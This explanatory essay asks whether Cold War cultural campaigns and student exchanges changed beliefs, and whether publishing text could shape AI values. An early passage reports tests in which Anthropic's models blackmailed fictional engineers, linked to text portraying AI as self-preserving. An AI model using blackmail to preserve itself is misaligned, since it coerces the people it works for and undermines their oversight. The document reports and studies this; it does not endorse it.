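# Have large cultural campaigns changed what societies believed, and could one change the values of AI?

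## What counts as a campaign, and what would show that it worked

A cultural seeding campaign is a large, deliberate effort to change what people believe by adding material to the culture they share, such as broadcasts, books, films, exhibitions or schooling. Governments have run many of them, and the foreign radio services of the Cold War are among the best known. It is hard to tell whether such campaigns changed many minds, because counts of transmitters, copies or listeners measure how much material went out and how many people it reached, but not how it affected them.

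People have recently begun to ask the same question about artificial intelligence. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous amount of published text, so publishing better text might produce better models. Some people are trying this. Silverbook proposed it in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*. *Make the future non human beings deserve*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, invites readers to generate pieces from which future systems might learn to reason better about animals and machines that could be sentient.

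Part of the motive is a worry that models pick up bad conduct from fiction about bad machines. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes this as a live concern among some researchers, and the developer Anthropic has endorsed a version of it. In tests, Anthropic's models had blackmailed fictional engineers, an example of misaligned behaviour, which goes against what developers and users intend. Euronews (2026) quoted the company as blaming internet text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical account in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* attributes the behaviour largely to the early stage of training on general text, which is a weaker claim than blaming stories about evil machines in particular.

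Results from people do not necessarily carry over to models, because a model does not choose its training data and its developers can remove whatever they dislike before training. Evidence that a campaign works, on people or on models, would also not show that anyone has the right to run it.

### Drawing the line around a campaign

An effort counts as a campaign if somebody intends it to change what people believe, if it is large enough to reach a substantial part of a population, and if it works through shared culture rather than bribes or threats. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) draw a similar boundary in *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence on persuasive messages. They study messages from a sender with at least a potential interest in changing what the receiver does, and they leave out payment and coercion. Their category is much wider, since it includes clothing catalogues and doorstep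 appeals for charity. School curricula fit a little awkwardly, because pupils cannot avoid their lessons, but curricula still count because a government that rewrites one changes what pupils read and hear.

Election advertising is deliberate and can be very large, but it has the narrower aim of influencing one choice on one date, after which the advertiser has little reason to care what the voter thinks. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a trial in which a candidate for governor of Texas let researchers decide at random which media markets got the advertisements early and which late. Daily polling showed strong but short-lived effects on how favourably voters saw the candidates. A candidate may be content with a lead that lasts until polling day, but an effect that fades so quickly is close to a failure for anyone trying to change what a society believes.

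Culture also changes people when nobody has planned it. As television spread across the United States in the 1950s, it lowered turnout in congressional elections by about 2 percentage points a decade, according to research by Gentzkow that the same survey covers. This was probably because viewers turned away from newspapers and radio, which carried more local news. A change in belief that follows a campaign may therefore have come from somewhere else in the culture.

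### Five outcomes that people confuse

A campaign can be judged by its reach or by its effect on knowledge, belief, perceived norms or behaviour. For a radio drama meant to persuade parents to keep their daughters in school, reach is the share of the population that heard it in a given period. Knowledge is what listeners learned, such as that secondary school is free. Belief is whether they now think girls should stay in school. The perceived norm is what they think their neighbours believe or approve of. Behaviour is whether their daughters attend school. A campaign can succeed on any one of these measures and fail on the others, and organisations that report a campaign's success often mean its reach.

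The perceived norm, people's idea of what is normal, is the least familiar of the five. It guides their conduct, but according to *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, it rarely matches how people around them behave. Prentice and Paluck (2020) compare a norm to a hypothesis that people keep testing. A hotel guest notices whether a roommate hangs up a used towel, or how many towels are on the housekeeping cart, and revises an estimate of what guests do. A drama could change behavior by changing perceived norms, without changing anyone's private opinions. A father who already wanted his daughter in school, but thought the village would disapprove, might send her once he thinks otherwise. Because his own opinion of schooling stayed the same, a survey of private opinions would not detect the change.

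In real data, too, one outcome can change without a detectable change in another. In 2005, about a month before an election for governor, researchers gave free subscriptions to *The Washington Post* to randomly chosen households in northern Virginia. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report no significant effect on political information or attitudes. Yet 67.2% of the group that got the *Post* said they had voted Democratic, against 56.0% of the group that got no paper. Someone who had measured only attitudes would have concluded that the newspaper had no effect. The trial had only about 1,000 people and the votes were self-reported, so the size of the gap is somewhat uncertain.

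### Three ways to get the wrong answer

People who choose to listen already differ from those who don't, a problem called selection. Viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, may vote Republican because of what they watch, but Jun and Lee (2018) point out in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that a person's politics may affect whether they watch.

Selection can make a campaign look less effective than it was, as well as more. Two famous studies, published in 1944 and 1954, followed American voters through presidential campaigns and found that most people ended up more convinced of the views they had started with. In the working-paper version of their survey, *Persuasion*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) add that very few voters switched parties, and that those who did had, if anything, seen less of the campaign than other people. A more likely explanation than campaigning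 backfiring is that people with firm loyalties follow politics closely and are also the hardest to persuade.

Without a comparison group, evaluators can also credit a campaign with changes that would have happened anyway. In 1912 a mail-order advertiser named Shryer printed a code in each advertisement and counted the replies that quoted it, but he could not tell how many of those customers would have bought without the advertisement.

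The third error comes from fear. A citizen of a police state has good reason to deny listening to a banned foreign station when a stranger asks. Fear can also inflate the apparent success of a government's own campaign, when people recite the approved opinion. Jun and Lee (2026), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, reanalyse a survey of Chinese students who had studied under a new political curriculum. They carefully describe their outcome as a "reform-aligned response", which a questionnaire can record whatever the student privately thinks.

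Researchers can get around selection in a few ways. In a field experiment, they decide at random which people or communities get the material, and the people left out become the comparison group. In a natural experiment, an accident, such as hills that block a signal, takes the place of random assignment. A cohort study compares people born at different times, who therefore had different schooling or media. Frightened respondents may still lie in any of these studies, so it helps to have an outcome that researchers can check without asking anyone, such as the public record of who voted.

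### The persuasion rate

Raw effects are hard to compare across studies, because one message may reach nearly everyone and another only a few. The usual remedy is the persuasion rate: the share of people reached, and not already convinced, whom a message moves. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give it as

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

where

- f is the persuasion rate, in percent;
- yT is the share of the treatment group, the people the researchers or an accident selected for the message, who do what the message asks;
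- yC is the same share in the comparison (control) group;
- eT and eC are the shares of the two groups who actually received the message;
- y0 is the share who would have done it with no message at all. Where nobody can observe y0, researchers usually put yC in its place.

The first fraction scales the effect up to account for people the message never reached, and the second to account for people who needed no persuading. The corrections can be large. In an example from the survey, a mailing raises turnout by 1 percentage point, but only 10% of the group received it and 80% would have voted anyway. The rate is then 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

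*Does canvassing increase voter turnout?* (Gerber and Green, 1999) reports a field experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, in which canvassers called on registered voters shortly before the November 1998 election and urged them to vote, without favouring a party. Turnout was 47.2% in the group assigned to canvassing and 44.8% in the comparison group. The canvassers reached only 27.9% of the people on their list, so the effect per person contacted was about 8.6 percentage points (2.4/0.279). Dividing that by the 55.2% who would not otherwise have voted gives a persuasion rate of about 15.6%. Mailed cards with the same message had a rate of about 1.0%, which is a minimum because the calculation assumes that everyone on the mailing list read them.

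Imai, in *Do Get-Out-the-Vote Calls Reduce Turnout?*, found mismatches between the experiment's design and what the fieldworkers did. Gerber and Green revised their data and retracted their original numbers, but in *Correction to Gerber and Green (2000), Replication of Disputed Findings* (2005), they maintain that their substantive findings still hold. The dispute was mainly about telephone calls, so the doorstep result is more secure.

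The formula itself has a deeper problem. Jun and Lee define the persuasion rate as the probability that a person acts when exposed, given that the same person would not have acted otherwise, and they show that the usual formula does not in general estimate that probability for any population. In New Haven, for example, the 2.4-point gap comes from people who opened the door, while the 55.2% describes the whole electorate. If people who answer the door are also keener voters, the ratio describes neither group. Assuming that a visit never puts anyone off voting, Jun and Lee's method applied to these summary figures gives only a range for the whole electorate, from about 4% to 100%. The range is so wide because the canvassing data contain almost nothing about how the people who never came to the door would have responded. By the same reasoning, *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity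 Designs* (2025) rejects an estimate of about 17% for Italians voting against Silvio Berlusconi's coalition as a valid rate for any meaningful group.

Published rates are still useful for telling a weak message from a strong one, but not for finer comparisons, such as between 8% and 11%. DellaVigna and Gentzkow expect the rate to vary with the quality of the message and the audience's prior beliefs.

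Studies that use vote share need to adjust their calculations to estimate how many people a campaign persuaded, because persuading one person can change the share by different amounts. Take a town of 100 adults where 28 vote Republican, 22 vote Democratic and 50 stay at home, so that Republicans have 56% of the vote. If a broadcast persuades one Democrat to switch, the Republican share rises to 58%. If it instead persuades one person who would have stayed at home to vote Republican, the share rises only to about 57%.

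The difference matters for Fox News. In 2000, the Republican vote share was 56.4% where local cable carried the channel and 56.0% elsewhere, and cable added only 3.7% of residents to the audience. From those figures, the simple formula gives a persuasion rate of roughly 25%. With the adjustment, DellaVigna and Gentzkow report 11.6%. *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, a fuller treatment, separates Democrats who switched from nonvoters who turned out, and estimates, in its baseline, that the channel persuaded 4 to 8% of its audience.

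### Why a persuasive message can barely move a society

In the main studies of partisan media in the survey, persuasion rates range from about 6% to 20%. Even rates this high may have little effect on a whole society, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that 80% of a country does not yet hold some belief, that a campaign reaches 25% of the population, and that its persuasion rate is 8%. The share of people who hold the belief rises by 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.80 = 1.6 percentage points, from 20% to 21.6%. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about 2.5 points either way at that level, so polls taken before and after the campaign would probably not detect the change. In a country of 50 million adults, the same change means that 800,000 more people hold the belief.

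The campaign's managers could instead truthfully say that about a quarter of the believers in the audience owe their view to the campaign, because belief within the audience rises from 20% to 26.4%. Jun and Lee call that share the backward persuasion rate. They also warn that a small average effect can mean either that the message is weak or that few people were open to persuasion in the first place, and these two problems have different remedies.

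Time matters at least as much as the rate of persuasion. If the campaign ran for ten years with the same audience, persuaded 8% of the remaining doubters in it each year and never lost a convert, opinion would move by about 11 points. It could never move by more than 20, because the campaign doesn't reach three quarters of the country. If converts drift back within months, as the Texas polling suggests they might, opinion after ten years could be about where it was after one. Reach and persistence therefore deserve as much attention as persuasiveness, and short studies measure persistence badly.

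### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Its developers assemble a training corpus, the body of text from which it learns, and software cuts the corpus into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word by OpenAI's rule of thumb. During pretraining, the longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a model whose developers, led by the Allen Institute for AI, published all the data. The developers began with a pool of over 9 trillion tokens and pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion. The training data differed greatly from the internet as a whole because they removed duplicates, gave science and software much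 more weight than those subjects have on the web, and ranked pages by quality. In one illustration of their method, they drop the lowest-ranked 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times.

Midtraining comes next and continues training on documents that the developers have chosen more narrowly. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe a stage that strengthens chosen skills, such as mathematics and coding, while keeping general ability. For Olmo 3 this stage took 100 billion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues label more than half of them synthetic, meaning that a model or a program wrote or reworked the text for training. Post-training then teaches the desired behaviour through sample answers, comparisons of better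 and worse answers, and rewards for good results. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), post-training used 45 billion tokens across the Olmo 3 family. That is less than 1% of the pretraining total. A novel of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens. If it survives the filters and appears once, it makes up roughly one part in 44 million of the pretraining corpus. If a developer put the same novel into the midtraining data, it would make up about one part in 750,000.

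## What archives show about magazines, exhibitions, books and exchanges

During the Cold War the United States spent heavily on cultural diplomacy, a state's use of arts, exhibitions, books and exchanges to win over foreign publics. It funded some of this openly and some through covert sponsorship, which hides the funder of a cultural product from its audience. Historians have reconstructed these campaigns mainly from archives: budgets, internal memos, circulation figures, visitors' comments, readers' letters and participants' memoirs.

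Papers like these are good evidence of what a campaign cost, what its organisers wanted and how some of the audience received it, but much weaker evidence that anyone changed their mind. Officials wrote many of them for superiors who controlled the next budget, and had little reason to track down people who had ignored the campaign. A letter of thanks from a reader in Warsaw proves that a book arrived and that the reader was glad to have it. A historian would also need a record of the reader's earlier views and a comparison group to learn whether the book changed the reader's beliefs, and hardly anyone collected either. Student exchanges are the main exception, because researchers have surveyed students before and after they went abroad.

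### The Congress for Cultural Freedom

The best-known covert campaign was aimed at intellectuals. In March 1949, 800 literary and artistic figures met at the Waldorf-Astoria Hotel in New York to call for peace with Stalin. The philosopher Sidney Hook organised a rival group, which put embarrassing questions to the Soviet delegates and took much of the publicity. According to the CIA's own account, *Origins of the Congress for Cultural Freedom, 1949-1950*, officers in its new covert-action office read the news reports and wondered how they could use people like Hook. That April they secretly paid delegates' travel costs for a counter-conference in Paris, but were disappointed when many of the speakers turned out to be anti-American.

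They did better in Berlin. Michael Josselson, a former cultural officer with the American occupation government, proposed a congress that was openly cultural rather than political, and the office drew up a budget of $50,000. The Congress for Cultural Freedom opened on 26 June 1950, just after North Korea invaded the South. Almost 200 delegates and 4,000 other people attended, and 15,000 Berliners came to the closing rally. Some people suspected the truth from the start. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Campaigning Culture and the Global Cold War*, the East German politician Gerhart Eisler called the delegates "literary apes" and "American secret police".

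The Congress became a permanent organisation in Paris, run by Josselson. It held dozens of conferences and ran more than twenty magazines. According to Spartacus Educational's *Congress for Cultural Freedom*, Thomas Braden, who headed the CIA division responsible for it, later put the subsidy at around $900,000 a year. That figure is rough at best because it is one official's recollection.

Josselson thought the London monthly *Encounter* was the best thing the Congress had, according to Harding's study of the magazine, *'Our greatest asset'*. The poet Stephen Spender and the American journalist Irving Kristol edited it from 1953. Melvin Lasky, another American, joined in 1958 and raised its circulation to over 30,000. Britain had more than 50 million people, so even if every copy had four readers, all in Britain, the magazine reached fewer than one person in 400. The Congress wanted these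 readers because they included novelists, critics, academics and politicians. Much of the magazine's content had little obvious connection with the Cold War, including Nancy Mitford's article on upper-class English speech and poems by Philip Larkin.

*The New York Times* reported the Congress's links to the CIA in 1966, and in 1967 the American magazine *Ramparts* exposed the front organisation that had passed on the money. Braden then confirmed the story in the *Saturday Evening Post* and added that an agent had become an editor of *Encounter*. Spender and the critic Frank Kermode, a co-editor, resigned. Prospect's *Cultural capital* (2022) notes that the British Foreign Office had also secretly paid for *Encounter*. The CIA had probably stopped paying by the time of the exposure. Harding links the change to a large Ford Foundation grant in 1964, while the CIA history dates the separation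 to 1966. About 20,000 readers stayed with the magazine after the scandal.

### Who controlled *Encounter*, and what its readers believed

Historians disagree about how much the CIA gained from its funding. Frances Stonor Saunders, in *Who Paid the Piper?* (1999), describes the agency as positioning intellectuals and their work "like chess pieces". Hugh Wilford, in *The CIA, the British Left and the Cold War* (2003), describes the editors and writers as more active, accepting American support but stubbornly pursuing their own interests.

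Harding mostly sides with Wilford. The surviving papers show only two cases in which Josselson stopped an article, and another of the Congress's magazines later published one of them. In 1955 Josselson complained to Kristol that *Encounter* was "the weakest link in the chain".

This is decent evidence against day-to-day censorship, but a sponsor who picks editors with the right opinions seldom needs to overrule them. Kermode said that Lasky's politics resembled the State Department's because Lasky thought the department was mostly right. The Irish writer Conor Cruise O'Brien, who read through back issues in 1963, complained that the magazine published truths that embarrassed the Soviet Union but softened those that embarrassed the United States. A historian would therefore find few banned articles whether the CIA had left the magazine alone or had chosen editors who already agreed with it.

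The historians Saunders and Wilford disagree about who shaped the contents of *Encounter*, but either could be right even if the magazine changed no reader's mind. A closely controlled magazine can fail to persuade its readers, and an independent one may persuade them more because they trust it. Measuring the effect would have required following readers and similar non-readers over several years, and even then, people who already agreed with the magazine might have been more likely to read it. This kind of selection affected the contributors too. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin said that he was "pro-American and anti-Soviet" anyway, and would not have minded the American money if the magazine had declared it.

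The CIA history nevertheless credits the Congress with helping to "negate Communism's appeal to artists and intellectuals". Communism did lose much of that appeal, but Western intellectuals had other strong reasons to leave it, including Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin and the Soviet invasion of Hungary, both in 1956. Michael Hochgeschwender, a historian whom Harding cites, thinks the Congress's role in Britain is almost impossible to quantify. Harding guesses that *Encounter* had only a marginal effect on British government.

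### The Moscow exhibition and the jazz tours

For six weeks in the summer of 1959, the United States Information Agency (USIA) showed Soviet visitors American cars, kitchens, fashion and modern art in a Moscow park. The official purpose of the American National Exhibition was to increase understanding between the two peoples. *Painting and Sculpture at the American National Exhibition in Moscow, 1959* (Chunikhin, 2018) quotes secret guidance that made freedom of choice and expression its main theme. The planners hoped that visitors would compare their own lives with what they saw and think less of the Soviet system.

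Even the attendance is uncertain. Wulf's *Moscow '59* (2010) puts it at more than 2.7 million, and the American papers that Chunikhin consulted give figures from 2 million to 3.5 million.

Visitors could write in comment books at the exit, and four of these survive. Chunikhin counted 1,454 comments in them, roughly one for every 2,000 visitors. Only 16 of the 112 comments that mention the art are openly favourable to it. Thirty-seven people wrote that they had enjoyed the show, especially the cars, but not the art. The organisers had chosen a wide range of styles to show that American artists were free, but only two commenters mentioned that idea.

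The comment books are a poor sample of visitors' opinions. The Soviet authorities sent agitators to write hostile remarks and posted people nearby to watch, and visitors caught writing something favourable could suffer for it at work. One book had a sheet praising capitalism glued to its last page, which someone had probably written beforehand and slipped to a guide. Guides and curators reported that visitors often gave their praise aloud instead of writing it down.

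Fear does not explain all the negative comments, though. Praising American cars was not the safe choice in Moscow, so visitors who praised the cars and attacked the paintings probably did dislike the paintings. The Soviet Union held its own exhibition in New York that summer, where about a million visitors had no reason to fear the secret police. The comments in its guestbooks were largely negative too, according to RFE/RL's *I'll Show You Mine... The Soviet And American Exhibitions Of 1959*. People with complaints may be more likely to write comments.

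No opinion poll seems to have measured what Soviet citizens thought before and after the exhibition. The closest evidence is a USIA tally of 7 favourable and 42 unfavourable comments on the art. The agency tallied only a selection of the comments, and how it chose them is unknown.

The organisers' reports are much more positive. The curator Richard McLanathan wrote that visitors had understood and accepted the message about freedom more widely than he could have expected. Chunikhin distrusts this, because the art had been attacked in the American Congress and the curators needed a success. Yet Chunikhin also calls the art section a success, mainly because it drew publicity and started arguments. This shows that the section got attention, but not that it changed minds. William Safire, the press agent for the model kitchen where Vice President Nixon and Khrushchev had their famous argument,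 claimed less. Wulf quotes him as saying that it "didn't change Russian public opinion", although it made people think that "maybe the enemy is only an adversary".

The guides' impressions depended heavily on whom they met. Thomas's *Report on Service with the America Exhibition in Moscow* (1960) draws on private conversations in four Soviet cities as well as work at the show. Thomas saw mostly well-dressed and hostile visitors in the first week, because officials controlled the tickets and gave them to privileged people first. Two decades later, a report published by the State Department on an American farming exhibition in six Soviet cities found that the average citizen wanted peace and more contact with Americans, but felt an equally strong sense of competition with the United States. Without comparable evidence from before the exhibitions, nobody can tell whether they changed either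 attitude.

The jazz tours left similar evidence. The State Department began sending jazz bands abroad in 1956, starting with Dizzy Gillespie's, and in 1962 Benny Goodman's band gave about thirty concerts in six Soviet cities. Attendance figures, press cuttings and embassy reports can show that people came and enjoyed the music, but not that they approved of the government that paid for the tour. The musicians did not always approve of it either. In 1957 Louis Armstrong gave up plans for a Soviet tour in protest at Washington's handling of school segregation in Little Rock, Arkansas, and a listener in Moscow could have admired him while thinking worse of the United States.

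### Ten million books

From 1956 to 1991 the CIA secretly sent Western books and magazines to readers in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. It posted some, gave others to travellers visiting the West, and had volunteers smuggle in the rest. Until 1970 the money went through organisations linked to Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, the American stations that broadcast to the region. In a review for the CIA (2025), the agency's chief historian puts the total at up to 10 million volumes. Over 35 years, that is fewer than 300,000 a year for a region of several hundred million people, though many copies must have passed from hand to hand.

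Alfred Reisch, who took part in the project for 15 years, wrote its most thorough history, *Hot Books in the Cold War* (2013). Baldyga's review of the book describes an operation that paid close attention to its readers. George Minden, a Romanian-born refugee who ran the project for most of its existence, collected thousands of their letters. Many thanked the supposed sponsors, while others, including one from the Military Political Academy in Warsaw, complained that parcels had not arrived. Readers often asked for dictionaries and English textbooks. The books sent included works by Albert Camus, Rosa Luxemburg and Henry Kissinger.

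The historian Mark Kramer, who introduces Reisch's book, says an assessment should establish five things: how many books went out, whether people received and read them, whether the books influenced their political views, how hard the authorities tried to stop them, and what difference the programme made to the Cold War. Reisch's evidence does not seem to establish all five, although Baldyga, a retired American diplomat, thinks it clearly does. The letters are strong evidence that books arrived and that people wanted them. But someone who risks trouble with the police to ask for a banned book is probably already unhappy with the government that banned it, so grateful letters cannot establish that the books changed anyone's politics.

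The authorities' alarm is better evidence, because they spent money acting on it. Communist governments employed thousands of postal and border officials to intercept Western literature. In 1976 Yuri Andropov, head of the Soviet security service, the KGB, reported to the party leadership that foreign newspapers and books were causing bad behaviour among students. Officials clearly believed the books were dangerous, but they could have been wrong, and a security chief might well have preferred to blame discontent on foreign books rather than on the system he was defending.

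The review for the CIA finds the case for the programme compelling. It notes that other writers increasingly reviewed or cited the books, which is more useful evidence than thank-you letters. Reisch went further and concluded that the programme, together with the radio broadcasts, had played "a decisive role" in the West's ideological victory. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Reisch left open whether the books or the radio had contributed more, and many of the same people presumably had access to both. By the late 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev's relaxation of censorship was also making the secret shipments less necessary. The most serious problem is that Reisch could not find Minden's detailed reports for the years after 1974, so the record is thinnest for the years when the communist governments weakened and fell.

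### What happens to exchange students

Erasmus, the European Union's student exchange programme, began in 1987, and some of its founders hoped it would make students more attached to Europe. In a survey described by ACA, a European association for academic cooperation, students' sense of belonging to the EU rose from 3.81 before their stay to 4.01 afterwards on a five-point scale. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the exchange caused the rise. Simply comparing former Erasmus students with other students is also unreliable, because those who chose to go may already have felt more attached to Europe.

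A better study surveys both groups twice, but two studies that did so reached opposite conclusions. Wilson (2011), in *What should we expect of 'Erasmus generations'?*, surveyed 99 Erasmus students and 145 who stayed at home. Mitchell, in *Rethinking the 'Erasmus Effect' on European Identity*, followed 1,729 students from 28 universities, including 294 who stayed at home, over about six months in 2012 and 2013.

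| Study and measure | Abroad: before, after | At home: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson: attachment to Europe (1 strongest, 4 weakest) | 2.18, 2.10 | 2.66, 2.63 |
| Wilson: political union (1 most in favour, 7 most opposed) | 2.85, 2.90 | 3.80, 3.71 |
| Mitchell: ever think of themselves as European | 89.6%, 95.4% | 88.8%, 86.0% |
| Mitchell: identification with Europe (0 weakest, 6 strongest) | 3.79, 3.91 | 3.78, 3.21 |

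Wilson's Erasmus students were more pro-European than the comparison group from the beginning, and the gap did not change significantly, which makes this a clear example of selection.

In Mitchell's study, the two groups started out almost identical. The exchange students then gained 0.12 points on the identification scale while the others lost 0.57, which gives an apparent effect of 0.69. More than four fifths of that comes from the fall among students who stayed at home. Europe was in a debt crisis at the time, so perhaps students at home became less attached to Europe while those abroad did not, in which case the exchange did protect their attachment. But 44% of the original respondents did not complete the second survey, and the universities recruited the stay-at-home students in various ways. Mitchell found no significant difference between the first answers of those who dropped out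 and those who completed both surveys. This makes bias from dropout less likely, but it can't rule out that students whose views had changed were more or less likely to reply. If the fall reflects who was sampled rather than a real change in views, the remaining effect is the exchange students' gain of 0.12 points, which is tiny.

Wilson's and Mitchell's results may differ partly because most of Wilson's exchange students were British students going to France or French students going to Britain. In Mitchell's larger sample, British students and students who went to Britain were the exceptions, and their identification with Europe fell slightly. Wilson's null result may therefore be weak evidence about exchanges that don't involve Britain, such as a German student going to Spain.

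The kind of stay could also matter. In a 2016 article for the LSE about a survey of some 1,200 Erasmus students and 300 others, Stoeckel concluded that social contact during an exchange can contribute to a European identity. Mitchell found a similar link between European identity and time spent with students from other European countries. However, students choose their friends, and those who are warming to Europe may seek out other Europeans. In *Becoming Europeans* (2018), Van Mol points out that few studies question students both before and after an exchange.

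*Study Abroad Programmes and Students' Academic Performance* (Granato, Havari and colleagues, 2021) used a stronger design to measure how exchanges affect academic results. A large Italian university ranks Erasmus applicants by a score. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off all wanted to go and differ very little, so a later difference between the two groups is probably due to the exchange. Surveying the same applicants about Europe would do much to settle whether exchanges change students' views of it. For now, the evidence supports an effect somewhere between none and moderate, even though an exchange lasts months and is far more intense than reading a magazine or visiting an exhibition.

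### Could a campaign work through a few influential people?

The organisers of these campaigns often did not try to persuade everyone. The USIA pictured its audience as a pyramid with intellectuals at the top, and the book programme began with select elites before it widened to students and others. A campaign might win over a few hundred writers, teachers and officials who later change a country's books and laws, even if polls of the general public show no change for years. If so, the small circulation of *Encounter* would not be evidence that the magazine failed.

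This argument is reasonable, but public opinion would also stay flat if the campaign had failed completely. To make the argument testable, its supporters need to identify whom the campaign reached, what those people believed beforehand, what they did differently because of it, and how their example spread.

The archives are fairly good on who took part. Tony Crosland, Denis Healey and Roy Jenkins wrote for *Encounter* and later became senior British ministers. Baldyga remembers a small library in Rome in the 1980s where visiting Poles chose books to be shipped home. One of them was Tadeusz Mazowiecki, who became Poland's prime minister in 1989.

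It is much harder to argue that American money changed what these men believed. The three British politicians belonged to the pro-American wing of the Labour Party, and Mazowiecki was already a prominent member of the opposition. Baldyga thought the names of Polish authors, editors and academics in Reisch's history looked like the American embassy's own contact list. The campaigners may have sought out people who were already sympathetic. Access to Western books also did not make everyone a dissident. Andropov's son Igor told Baldyga in 1974 that he enjoyed American novels, and Igor later served as the Soviet ambassador to Greece.

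The books may still have helped people who already agreed, by giving them arguments, information or the encouragement to carry on. A campaign that kept a small opposition going without converting anybody might matter a great deal once a government began to weaken. This is probably the most plausible version of the elite-first argument for Poland, but it is a claim about knowledge and behaviour more than about belief.

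Historians could test the elite-first argument with the book programme. Postal censors seized some parcels and missed others, and readers wrote to say which had arrived. A researcher could compare what writers with similar views published after their parcels arrived or disappeared. If the writers who got the books took up the ideas in them sooner, and others then borrowed those ideas from them, that would support the argument. If both groups went on to write much the same things, that would count against it, at least for books. The comparison would be imperfect, because censors probably watched known dissidents more closely. It would also require detailed delivery records, and Reisch suspected that Minden had destroyed the later ones when the operation closed in 1991.

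## What audience surveys showed about Cold War radio

Western governments broadcast to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe for decades, and some broadcasters tried hard to find out who was listening. Their surveys give a fair idea of how many people the stations reached. They also show that listeners and non-listeners sometimes held very different opinions, but it is much harder to tell whether the radio caused the difference.

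### The stations

The US government founded Voice of America (VOA) in 1942 to carry American news, policy and entertainment abroad. In Britain, the Foreign Office paid for the BBC's foreign-language services and chose the languages, while the BBC decided what to broadcast.

Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty concentrated on news about listeners' own countries that local censors suppressed, so that each service could stand in for a free domestic station. Radio Free Europe, which opened in 1950, served Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania. Radio Liberty began broadcasting to the Soviet Union in March 1953. Both worked from Munich and relied heavily on émigré staff.

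The CIA created and secretly funded the two stations. Parta's *Under the Radar* recounts how they nearly shut down in the early 1970s, after the CIA's role became public. Congress then funded them openly, and they merged in 1976. By the late 1980s Radio Liberty was broadcasting in twelve languages, including Ukrainian, Georgian and Uzbek, while VOA broadcast to the Soviet Union in nine and the BBC only in Russian.

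### Interviewing a country from the outside

Soviet officials would have seen an audience survey for Radio Liberty as little better than espionage, so the station's researchers questioned Soviet citizens visiting the West. An early attempt at the 1958 Brussels World's Fair reached just over 300 visitors, 65 of whom had listened to Radio Liberty. Eugene Parta joined this work in 1969 and later directed it. From the early 1970s, the researchers hired independent survey institutes, whose interviewers looked for tourists, sailors and business travellers in places such as Copenhagen shops selling cheap Western goods. They had completed more than 50,000 interviews by 1990.

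For years the travellers did not know they were being surveyed. Parta (2007), in *SAAOR Survey Methodology*, explains that the interviewer brought up radio and newspapers in casual conversation and filled in the questionnaire afterwards. The interviewers did not know that any one station had a special interest in the answers. When the researchers tried an open questionnaire in 1977 and 1978, far more people refused. In 1984 the European association of market researchers objected that the covert method denied people the chance to refuse. An Austrian institute then got round the problem by printing the questions on the back of large cards with views of Vienna on the front. It suspected that travellers were less afraid of answering than of being seen to answer.

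The travellers were more often male, urban, educated and middle-aged than other Soviet adults, and about a quarter belonged to the Communist Party, compared with 9% of adults. To correct for these differences, Radio Liberty used a computer simulation developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

The simulation first needed a detailed breakdown of the population. The Soviet census published only simpler tables, but an algorithm by the Harvard statistician Frederick Mosteller could combine them. Suppose a researcher knows how many people live in each region and how many finished secondary school, but not how many finished secondary school in each region. The algorithm starts with a guess at the full table, scales the rows to match the regional totals, scales the columns to match the education totals, and repeats until both fit. *The MIT Mass Media Computer Simulation Methodology*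 (Parta, 2007) reports that the result had 480 groups, defined by age, education, sex, town or country, region and party membership. The team used the same algorithm to estimate the share of each group that listened, multiplied that share by the size of the group, and added up the results.

Some of these groups had almost no interviewees. Few elderly, uneducated women from villages travelled to the West, for example, so a handful of interviews, or none, had to represent millions of people. This gap matters less because educated city-dwellers did most of the listening, and interviewers met them often.

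The more serious problem is that the authorities screened travellers for loyalty. The simulation could give party members their proper weight, but non-members had passed the same screening, and *Measuring the Audience to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (Parta, 2007) acknowledges that the simulation could not correct for this. Loyal people may have listened less than others, or been less willing to admit listening, which would make the estimates too low. But people who wanted to see the West may have been unusually curious about Western news.

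The surveys also involved a conflict of interest. Parta writes that Radio Liberty survived several attacks from officials and members of Congress because his unit could show that the station had a large audience. VOA, the BBC and the West German station Deutsche Welle relied on the same data, so none of the main users had much reason to want a lower audience estimate.

### How well the estimates held up

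Soviet sociologists also measured the same audience for their own purposes. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Institute of Sociology in Moscow questioned 6,365 people in six cities, and its results reached the West in 2004. More comparisons became possible in 1990, when Western organisations could for the first time commission Soviet institutes to measure listening to Western radio. The figures below come from Parta's *Comparison of SAAOR Findings with Data from the Archives* and *Data Validation* (both 2007).

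| Measure | Radio Liberty's traveller surveys | Surveys inside the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Any Western station, weekly, about 1980 | 25.7% | 27% (cities only) |
| Any Western station, less regular listening included, about 1980 | 34% | 62% (cities only) |
| Listeners who gave music or entertainment as a motive | about 20% | about 69% |
| Any Western station in the past year, 1990 | 29% | 30% and 33% |
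| Radio Liberty in the past year, 1990 | 19.1% | 13% and 14.2% |

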